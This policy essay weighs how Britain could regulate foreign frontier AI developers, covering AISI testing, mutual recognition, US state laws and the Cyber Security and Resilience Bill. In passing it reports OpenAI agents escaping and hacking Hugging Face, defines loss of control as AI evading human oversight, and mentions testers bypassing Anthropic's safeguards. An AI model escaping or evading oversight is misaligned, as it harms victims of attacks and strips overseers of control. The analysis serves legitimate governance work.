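That government was Labour, which had promised binding rules in its 2024 manifesto. According to ControlAI, in the following months technology secretary Peter Kyle said that Labour would make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, and the government said it would turn AISI into a statutory body. No frontier AI bill followed. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had joined a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025).

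The pressure grew after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In early September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked whether ministers still considered voluntary commitments sufficient. Ten days later, the chair of another parliamentary committee called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). On 23 September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

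Narayan was less open to a new law at Labour's party conference. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. A lawyer quoted by Breese thought the copyright claim overstated the law, since copyright owners generally enforce their rights by suing and training on unlicensed material is unlikely to be a crime. Even if Narayan had been right, his argument applied only to models built in Britain and was no reason to think that British users were safe from models built in California.

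The business committee opened its inquiry on 13 October with a hearing at which former OpenAI and Anthropic employees said they had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Meanwhile, the government was seeking some powers over foreign developers through a cyber security bill (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026), but the bill was not the frontier AI law that Labour had promised.

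On 6 December, less than three weeks after the committee published its report, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He feared that Britain could lose access to frontier models and said that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called that week for testing before release to become the norm. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

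South Korea has shown that one country can pass a law covering frontier developers abroad. Reynolds's claim that no country could act alone is stronger if he meant mandatory independent testing, because neither South Korea nor the EU makes release depend on a government's approval of the results. His worry about access, which is a prediction about how companies would respond, deserves more attention than that claim.

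### Would developers stop cooperating with the testers?

Officials also have the narrower fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Testing an unfinished model may reveal embarrassing weaknesses, and a developer has less reason to let AISI do it if the findings could lead to an order against the developer.

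To address this, Ritchie would make AISI and the regulator separate bodies, with strict limits on what they can share. He points out that financial regulation dealt with a similar problem decades ago, and that developers already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to existing regulators. ControlAI would instead turn AISI into the regulator. That would keep scarce experts in one place but make any barrier between testing and enforcement much harder to maintain.

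US aviation offers some support for separation. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collects confidential safety reports from pilots and removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally cannot use these reports to punish the people who made them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. This gives pilots a reason to report mistakes they might otherwise hide. But anonymity is possible there because NASA receives reports from thousands of people. If AISI warned a regulator about an unreleased model with unusual hacking abilities, the regulator could probably guess who had built it.

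The barrier also has to deal with AISI's most serious findings. Suppose AISI's testers discover that a model due for release next week can help a novice make a pathogen. If AISI keeps this from the regulator, the regulator won't know about a danger that the state's own experts have found. If AISI can pass it on, developers will know that their most damaging information is not confidential. A narrow exception for imminent and severe danger seems the best compromise. Developers could still speak freely about ordinary flaws, though some might hesitate to share the models that most need testing.

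The regulator would need its own way to get evidence in the remaining cases. It could require developers to submit test results and could commission new tests, without seeing what developers had told AISI in confidence. This would be expensive, and the two bodies would compete for the same small group of specialists, but the system would no longer depend entirely on AISI's access.

Evidence is mixed on whether voluntary access works better than access required by law. Some developers refused AISI access in 2024, even though Britain had no frontier AI regulator that might have deterred them from cooperating. Ritchie also warns that cooperation may weaken as models become more dangerous, because a company that learns of a risk from AISI could face negligence claims if it ignores the warning. But AISI examined Mythos while the EU, which had a law, spent months asking Anthropic for access. AISI's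 expertise and existing relationship with the company may explain the difference, but the case does suggest that voluntary cooperation can sometimes get a government access sooner than legislation.

Information barriers can't prevent a company from retaliating. A developer that objected to a British regulator could stop working with AISI even if AISI shared nothing with the regulator. A legal right of access would help once the company wanted to sell the model in Britain, because refusal would then put those sales at risk. It would help much less with an unreleased model on a server in California, and AISI's early access is most valuable before release.

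## The case for relying on the developer's home government and shared assurance

A host state that relies on the developer's home government benefits from powers it could not use itself. A British regulator may be unable to reach an unreleased model on a server in California, but American courts and officials can do so easily. They can demand documents and question staff under oath, even before the developer has decided whether to sell the model abroad. Reliance also saves effort. If forty countries each tested every new model, a developer would have to answer forty sets of questions, and most of those countries would lack the specialists to judge the answers.

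Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach for the law that Labour had promised, in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. Their paper came out of a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They accept that British law must cover foreign developers, at least those whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK, but they warn against asserting too much power abroad. They prefer a network of evaluators and regulators in different countries that give one another assurances about safety. Britain would accept credible assurances from foreign authorities but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

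No state can create such a network alone, as Caputo and colleagues concede. The closest existing one is an international network of government AI safety institutes. Its founding members included the US, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Kenya, according to CEPA, a think tank. The institutes compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but they do not issue findings that another country's regulator has agreed to accept.

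### How mutual recognition works

Countries have long experience of accepting one another's checks on dangerous products. An agreement to do so usually needs four things:

1. The two countries compare their rules and satisfy themselves that each set gives roughly the same protection, even if the wording differs.
2. Each country examines the other's inspectors. It wants to know whether they have enough legal power, skill and independence from the companies they inspect, and it often sends its own staff to watch them work.
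3. The inspectors share their evidence, including reports that contain trade secrets. This often requires a change in the law or a formal promise of confidentiality.
4. Each country keeps the right to ask for more, to inspect for itself or to suspend recognition if it loses confidence in the other.

A country can accept another country's evidence about a model and still make its own decision about the risk. For example, an American inspector might test whether a frontier model helps novices make a pathogen, then send the British regulator the full results, including any unfavorable ones. The regulator would use these results instead of repeating the tests, but it could still decide that the remaining risk was too high for Britain.

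Comparable rules may be the easiest of the four to achieve. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in both American state bills and approaches abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Trust in the inspectors is harder to achieve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that an international agency could monitor national regimes, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. Countries without a certified regime would lose the right to import advanced AI chips. That might persuade a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

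### What the 737 MAX did to trust between regulators

When Boeing designs an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the design and certifies it. Before an airline in Europe can fly it, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must approve it too. Under an agreement between the EU and the US, EASA *validates* the FAA's certificate instead of repeating the whole examination. It studies the design to find the parts that are new or fall under different European rules, examines those, and relies on the FAA for the rest. The FAA does the same for Airbus designs that EASA has certified. For simple changes to an existing aircraft, each authority accepts the other's approval without a technical review.

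The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this system. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and EASA validated the certificate soon afterwards. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 then killed 346 people. In both, software that Boeing had added to the aircraft pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. EASA had relied on the FAA, which had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf and had an incomplete picture of what the software could do.

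The right to suspend recognition then proved useful. China grounded the aircraft one day after the second crash, EASA after two days and the FAA after three. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. EASA carried out its own review and flight tests and cleared it ten weeks later, under slightly different conditions. EASA has also examined Boeing's later designs more closely. The US Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who certify aircraft and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

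The two authorities kept recognition but made it less automatic, because neither had the resources to repeat all of the other's work. A host state could do the same with AI by testing a few dangerous abilities itself, relying on the home state for the rest, and testing more if it found discrepancies. However, EASA could do this because it had engineers able to question Boeing's design. A country with no AI testers of its own couldn't tell when to stop trusting the home state.

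### Inspecting medicine factories abroad

Medicines are a closer match for development-stage duties, because inspectors check how a company makes its products as well as the products themselves. The European Medicines Agency has estimated that about 80% of active-ingredient manufacturers are outside the EU, so European and American inspectors travel to factories in countries such as India and China. They have no right to force their way in, but under a 2012 law the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine out of the United States if the factory delays or refuses an inspection.

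In 1998, the EU and the US signed an agreement to recognise each other's factory inspections, but the part on medicines did not work for almost two decades. The FDA first wanted to be sure that every EU country's inspectorate was as good as its own, and its officials went to watch European inspectors being audited. By November 2017, when a revised version of the agreement took effect, the FDA had accepted eight of the 28 national inspectorates. It accepted the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019. Since then, European importers have not had to retest batches of medicine that arrive from the US with the right paperwork, and both sides can send more inspectors to riskier places.

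The agreement covers only factory inspections, so the FDA and the European authorities still decide separately whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. Either side can still inspect a factory itself. The FDA had to make a formal confidentiality commitment in 2017 before it could share complete inspection reports, including trade secrets.

AI regulators don't have 21 years, but they could move faster because only a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen competent institutes are involved, whereas the medicines agreement covers thousands of factories. European authorities generally treat a factory inspection as valid for up to three years, and a developer may release several frontier models in that time. It would therefore make more sense to recognise inspections of the developer, covering its testing, security and chain of approval, than to negotiate over each model. The home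 inspector would visit regularly, and host states would ask for extra evidence only about models with unusual abilities.

### What American oversight offers a foreign regulator

For frontier AI, the US has state laws, a formally voluntary federal review and company promises, but no equivalent of the FAA.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which makes SB 53 one of the few laws that clearly cover the period before release. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people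 are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. A foreign regulator can read the published frameworks and reports, but has no right under SB 53 to see incident reports. The law allows California to share those with its own legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. If a model in San Francisco gets out of control in a way that threatens hospitals in Portugal, the law doesn't entitle Portugal to see the report. Portuguese victims still count under the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than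 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, with no requirement that the harm occur in America.

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 and is now similar to California's SB 53, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a comparable law. None of the three states requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

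The federal government looks at models earlier. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets companies submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and concerns national security. The order's aims, as quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), include protecting "American ingenuity and intellectual property" from adversaries.

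The review may be less voluntary than it looks. In August, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) likewise says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. When Washington holds back a dangerous model, people in other countries are safer too. But a foreign regulator can't build on a decision without knowing the criteria behind it. The review process is confidential, as ARI (2026) and other groups complained to Trump in September, and part of the testing is classified. The European Commission got access to Anthropic's Mythos model by negotiating with the company.

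The White House Accord on Super Intelligence might produce more useful evidence. Trump signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports.

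In December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the companies as saying only that they "will aim" to convene the board committees by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

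An auditor who works inside the developer could give a foreign regulator information it lacks. But under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the findings to be shared with any government. A host state could ask the companies for the audit reports, and it would learn something from which ones refused.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start". In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly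 reception outside Anthropic.

| Measure | Is it binding? | What a foreign regulator may see | Whose safety it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Published frameworks and model reports, but no right to incident reports | Anyone whom a catastrophe could harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Published frameworks and model reports | Anyone whom a catastrophe could harm |
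| June 2026 executive order | Not on paper, though the government reportedly blocks releases | Nothing by right | Mainly the United States, through its national security |
| White House Accord | No | Whatever the companies choose to share | "The American people and the world", in the accord's words |
| Amodei's proposal | No, it is an outline for a law | It would depend on the law Congress passed | The public in general, if Congress adopted it |

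Some proposals in Congress would fit the reliance model much better. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Those evaluators could do for AI what FDA inspectors do for medicines, provided the law let them share what they found. But none of the bills has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed.

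### Assurance about Chinese models

China checks AI services before release more formally than the US does. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The technical standard behind the assessment lists 31 kinds of risk, and one of its tests requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.

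These rules are binding, but they are of little use to a regulator in London or Nairobi. Many of the forbidden answers are political, starting with content that offends "core socialist values", and a model could pass and still give useful help with a cyber attack. The rules also exempt services that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons and loss of control, but only as guidance. So even the first step towards recognition, comparing rules, would be difficult. The later steps would be harder, since Western regulators would have to trust inspectors who answer to the Chinese Communist Party, and China would have to share the inspectors' reports.

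Some cooperation is possible without that much trust. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for the US and China to report AI incidents to each other. A warning that a model has escaped is useful even to a country that distrusts the sender on everything else. Other host states would need access to the hotline or one of their own.

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so foreign testers can also examine the finished models without anyone's permission. British and American institutes jointly examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 this way in July 2026. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering free evaluations and safety certificates to draw open-weight developers into the system. A Chinese company that wants European or British customers might accept. But its certificate would be based on tests of the model, which provide little evidence of how the company trained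 or secured it.

### Would a home state protect its own companies?

Officials in the home state often see the developer's success as a national interest, and they answer to voters who may own shares in it or work for it. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and Trump told reporters after signing the accord that AI companies should police themselves. A government with these priorities may accept a thin risk assessment because a rival country is about to release its own model. It may also act in its own interest by cutting off allies' access to frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes from the US export directive of June 2026 that such access can end regardless of alliances.

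Supporters of reliance reply that the home state's own people usually face the same dangers. OpenAI's escaped agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, and a pandemic that began with help from an American model would harm Americans too. Domestic pressure for stricter rules is therefore strong. In a letter published by ARI (2026), twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, told Senate leaders that audits of AI models must be compulsory and independent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may make such rules more likely.

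This reply is persuasive for catastrophes but much less so for harm that falls mostly abroad. An American inspector has little reason to check whether a model's safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English, or whether it can be used to manipulate an election in Moldova. The host state would have to specifically request these tests or run them itself, as EASA does where European rules differ. No home government will readily tell foreigners about a model's ability that its own intelligence services would like to use against them.

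Supporters also argue that a home state that covers up for its companies will eventually lose other countries' trust. The FAA's reputation suffered badly after the 737 MAX crashes, and Boeing now faces more scrutiny in Europe. If host states stopped trusting American checks on AI, American developers would have to satisfy each country separately, so the US government has a commercial reason to keep its inspectors honest.

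That incentive exists only if host states demand checks. European regulators can excuse an American factory from inspection because they could otherwise keep its medicines out. American developers already sell their models in Britain without any government's assurance, so they would lose nothing if Britain threatened to stop trusting American inspectors. A host state that wants to rely on another country's regulator therefore needs its own law requiring checks, so that developers benefit from that reliance. It also needs enough expertise to notice the other regulator's mistakes.

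## The case for voluntary testing and rules on domestic users

British officials can inspect a water company in Yorkshire and fine it for careless security, but they can only ask a developer in California to let them test an unreleased model. Supporters of the fourth position therefore think the state should test models by agreement with developers and apply binding rules only to organisations within its own territory.

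Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it gives AISI early access to models. AISI can offer developers expertise in weapons and hacking that companies find hard to hire, and a developer does not risk a fine by showing it an unfinished model. Engineers can therefore discuss a weak safeguard frankly and work with AISI on a better one, which also makes trust easier to build.

Britain also has a lot to lose from a quarrel. Smith argues that the country depends on American and Chinese models and needs to get them quickly, partly because they help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its owner is American.

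The argument for regulating AI at the point of use is more about context. The same model may draft emails for a law firm and suggest doses on a hospital ward. A health regulator knows how a wrong dose reaches a patient and which checks would catch it, whereas a regulator of models would have to learn about hospitals, banks and power stations. Rules for British hospitals are also unlikely to cause a dispute over jurisdiction.

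Perhaps the best argument for domestic rules is that they can work no matter who built the model. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer from an attacker using an American, Chinese or stolen model. Such attacks are becoming more common. According to a transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

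The government is funding defences as well as writing rules. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots with frontier AI helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The Budget then provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). This approach does much less against biological weapons, because fixing software does not protect people from a new virus.

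### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot do

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. A test before release usually involves four steps:

1. The developer gives AISI access to the model, sometimes with the safeguards switched off so that testers can see its full abilities.
2. Specialists measure what the model can do in dangerous fields. They might ask it for help with laboratory work, or let it attack a simulated computer network.
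3. Testers try to get round the safeguards.
4. AISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead.

Voluntary testing can lead a company to change how it protects its model without a government order. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found a way around its safeguards that worked on many kinds of request, and that it had restructured the safeguards in response.

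In October 2026, the Cabinet Office said that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and says its job includes developing and testing ways to reduce risk.

But AISI cannot demand a model or decide how much time it gets for testing. It also has no right to see a developer's records, question its staff or require a repair. Companies may also limit what evaluators tell the public. Byrne told the Prime Minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

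Ministers face the same limit. In the Cabinet Office announcement, Narayan, the AI minister, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," but he could not enforce this advice.

### What AISI's directors told the Prime Minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (29 November 2026) that companies were now using AI to build their next models. They saw evidence that this was speeding up development, but were highly uncertain how far the acceleration would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*.

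The next day, Burnham read two passages from the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. In the second, the directors warned that, unless something changes, AI could improve too quickly for people to supervise or control it. They said they "remain highly uncertain" about this. It is still striking that officials put the warning in writing, because their institute sees some models before the public does and depends on good relations with the companies that build them.

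Burnham responded with four "guardrails" for international agreement:

- Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

He told the committee that the experts might work inside the companies. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. AISI will publish proposed standards before that, and Burnham has offered AISI's help to companies that want independent evaluation.

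The letter is hard to reconcile with the view that voluntary testing and rules on domestic users are enough. If AI systems in a Californian laboratory start to improve their successors faster than people can check them, new duties on British hospitals will not slow the process. AISI could warn ministers, but only if the company had let it test the systems.

Supporters can fairly reply that a British statute might not stop that work either, and that a government with respected testers is more likely to persuade the countries that can stop it. Burnham said people in the leading laboratories had told him that intervention was needed. But his third guardrail goes beyond rules on domestic users. It would let outsiders check development itself, and Britain needs the developer's consent or the help of its home government for that.

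### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain's binding rules mostly cover the organisations that use technology. The main new measure is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced on 12 November 2025, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) from DSIT, then the department responsible for technology. The bill updates 2018 rules on the security of computer systems behind essential services. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and careless ones would face larger fines.

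The bill did not originally target AI developers. In September 2026, ministers rejected amendments in the House of Lords that would have brought AI vendors into it. But on 12 October, after OpenAI's escaped agents had hacked Hugging Face, the government said it would explore how the bill could protect essential services from *loss of control*, in which autonomous AI systems evade human oversight. It also wanted to learn about near misses.

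Ministers tabled a new clause on 19 October, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as helping the government to understand AI-related security incidents and prevent repeats. Ministers would set the details through secondary legislation after consulting industry. The government also proposed to limit the sharing of information abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Five Eyes include the United States, where most frontier developers are based, so British officials could still tell the US government about an incident.

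The bill was not yet law at the end of November. Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the Lords had defeated the government twice in October and that a major vote was due on 24 November. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office was still promising to pass the bill. It also promised to propose another amendment, under which ministers would review whether the rules should cover government services. The bill excluded most of the public sector, even though a recent attack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions.

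### Could a foreign developer fall under the bill?

Smith wrote in UnHerd that the new clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world", with broad discretion to inspect them and make them test their models. A government factsheet, however, describes it as a narrow measure for operators that the bill already regulates. The difference depends largely on who can become a *regulated person*, the bill's term for an organisation that has duties under it.

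| Who the bill would regulate | Example | How a frontier AI developer might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of essential services | A hospital trust or an electricity network | Not merely by selling them a model |
| Data centres above a size threshold | A site that stores patient records | By running one in the UK |
| Cloud providers, search engines and online marketplaces | A cloud company that resells models | Possibly, if its online service counts as cloud computing |
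| Large and medium managed service providers | A firm that runs a hospital's computers | Possibly, if its agents manage customers' systems |
| Large load controllers | A firm that controls many car chargers remotely | Very unlikely |
| Critical suppliers | A supplier that a regulator has designated | By designation |

The 2018 rules already covered cloud providers. In a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister explained that managed service providers were being added because their deep access to customers' systems makes them attractive to attackers. An AI agent with similar access would pose a similar problem. One Lords amendment to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have excluded companies that sell or support software without continuing administrative access. Under that wording, a developer that only sold a model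 would not count as a managed service provider, but one whose agents ran a hospital's network might.

Being based abroad does not automatically exempt an organisation from a country's rules. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the bill applies to the types of organisation it newly covers if they provide the relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established.

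Critical suppliers are the category on which Smith relies. As introduced, the bill let a regulator designate a supplier that met four conditions:

- It supplies goods or services directly to an operator of essential services, or to a digital or managed service provider under the regime.
- It relies on computer systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service.
- The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life in some part of the UK.

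Suppose an American developer sells a British electricity network an agent that runs on the developer's own computers and balances supply and demand across a region. If a failure on those computers could cause a blackout, the regulator has a good case for designating the developer. It would not have a good case if the network's staff used the developer's chatbot only to draft letters, because an outage would just be a nuisance.

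The word "directly" can also make it harder to cover the American developer. If the network buys its agent from a British software firm that runs it on the American model, the obvious supplier is the British firm. The case for covering the developer is even weaker if the network downloads an open-weight model and runs it itself. Smith thinks the developer of such a model could be covered, but the developer may have no contract with the network and may run no computers whose failure would affect the network.

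The bill could cover a foreign developer, as UnHerd says, but the factsheet is right that making frontier models is not enough to bring a developer under it. Smith's description of the inspection powers has some basis in the 2018 rules, which let inspectors enter business premises, obtain documents, question people, and carry out tests or tell the regulated organisation to carry them out. How far ministers would extend such powers to AI depends on secondary legislation they have not yet written.

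Even a designated developer would probably have far fewer development-stage duties than the EU AI Act imposes. The bill is about keeping essential services running, so a regulator might ask how the developer secures the agent that balances the grid, and whether the agent could get out of control. It would have much less reason to ask whether another of the company's models helps novices make a pathogen.

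Some MPs wanted a more direct power. Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment would have allowed regulations letting ministers shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. This could have stopped a foreign developer's model on a British server, but the same model could have kept running on a server in Texas.

### Passing safety demands up the supply chain

A government can also influence foreign developers through their customers. In August 2026, British ministers proposed a power to intervene, possibly with a ban, when essential services buy from risky vendors. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reports that the concern was vendors with connections to hostile states. The same method could work for AI safety. Britain could forbid its electricity networks to buy AI agents from any developer that had not let an independent evaluator test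 them. The legal duty would fall on a company in Britain, and the developer would have to allow the test if it wanted to sell to that company.

A less drastic method is to make customers obtain certain rights in their contracts. EU law on financial technology already does this. When a bank depends on an outside technology company for an important function, its contract must give the bank and its regulators rights to inspect and audit the supplier. An American cloud company accepts such terms because it wants European banks as customers. For a frontier model, a hospital's contract might require the developer to:

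- share the results of relevant safety tests
- give notice before changing the model
- report serious incidents within a day
- keep an older version available if the new one performs badly

Contracts can bind a developer where statutes are hard to enforce, because the developer has agreed to them. If it breaks a promise, a customer such as a hospital can withhold payment, leave or sue. The trade body techUK (2026) sees commercial pressure in the same direction. It argues that as AI agents run more of customers' operations, accountability is moving from those customers to the technology companies that supply them.

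Customers that spend more can demand more. A clinic that pays £20 a month for each of its 30 staff is worth £7,200 a year to the developer, and will have to accept the standard terms or go without. If the whole National Health Service in England bought the same subscription for its roughly 1.5 million staff, the contract would be worth £360 million a year, or 1.8% of sales for a developer with a turnover of £20 billion. The developer might well negotiate its terms for a contract of that size.

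Small organisations could therefore buy through a central public contract, or ministers could publish minimum terms that every hospital must use. Without such help, a strict duty on deployers may punish a clinic for lacking information that the developer refuses to give it. Long supply chains make this worse. The clinic may have a contract with a British software firm, which has one with a cloud company, which has one with the developer. The software firm cannot promise the clinic an audit that it has no right to carry out itself.

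Even powerful customers mostly ask about their own risks. A bank wants a reliable model and wants the bank's data to stay confidential. It gains little from paying for tests of whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, and it has no obvious reason to ask about models the developer uses only internally. The government has a reason to ask about both, because it is responsible for the safety of everyone in the country. It could make those tests a condition of its contracts, including in the parts of the public sector that the bill leaves out. A developer that did not want government work could still refuse.

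## Whether the law can bind a developer abroad

The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings remarked that Parliament could make it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris. English courts would have to recognise the offence, but a smoker who stayed in Paris could ignore it. A British law on how companies train AI in California would have a similar weakness, but it would be easier to enforce because those companies have customers, staff and money in Britain.

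Lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers, which an essay listed by The ALI Adviser calls jurisdiction to prescribe, to adjudicate and to enforce:

- To *prescribe* is to make the rule, for instance that every frontier developer must test whether its models help with weapons.
- To *adjudicate* is to decide a case, perhaps by ruling that an American developer skipped the tests.
- To *enforce* is to act on the decision by taking money, searching an office or shutting down a server.

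International law gives states wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad but very little to enforce them there. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law specifically permits it. A country's law can therefore cover a developer in San Francisco without giving the regulator any way to make it hand over documents or pay a fine.

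### Grounds for regulating conduct abroad

The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law by American jurists, lists the main grounds on which a country may make rules:

- territory, which covers conduct that takes place at least in substantial part inside the country
- effects, which covers conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect inside the country
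- nationality, which covers what a country's own citizens and companies do anywhere
- protection of the state, which covers a narrow class of foreign conduct directed against it, such as forging its currency

The home state can rely on both territory and nationality to claim jurisdiction. A host state can usually rely on territory if the developer sells its model there. Otherwise, it must rely on the effects of the developer's conduct within its borders.

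For decades, competition authorities have acted against conduct abroad because of its effects at home. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the European Commission could act against Intel over its dealings with a Chinese computer maker, because they would foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. A safety regulator, however, wants to act before any harm occurs. The Restatement covers conduct that "has or is intended to have" an effect, and the later edition quoted by the open casebook H2O covers only conduct that "has" one. Carelessly developing a model that has not yet hurt anyone does not clearly fit either description. The host state could reply that a serious risk is itself an effect, and few governments would agree to wait for harm to occur. But the state's legal position is less secure than when the developer sells to its residents.

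British courts also presume that Parliament does not mean to regulate foreigners abroad unless it indicates otherwise. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) recounts how this presumption protected KBR, an American company with no corporate presence in the UK. The Serious Fraud Office had ordered KBR to produce documents from abroad, but in 2021 the Supreme Court found nothing in the statute to show that such orders could reach a foreign company. An AI law that let a regulator demand "any relevant document" could fail in the same way, so Parliament would have to state that the power extends to foreign developers and to records they keep abroad.

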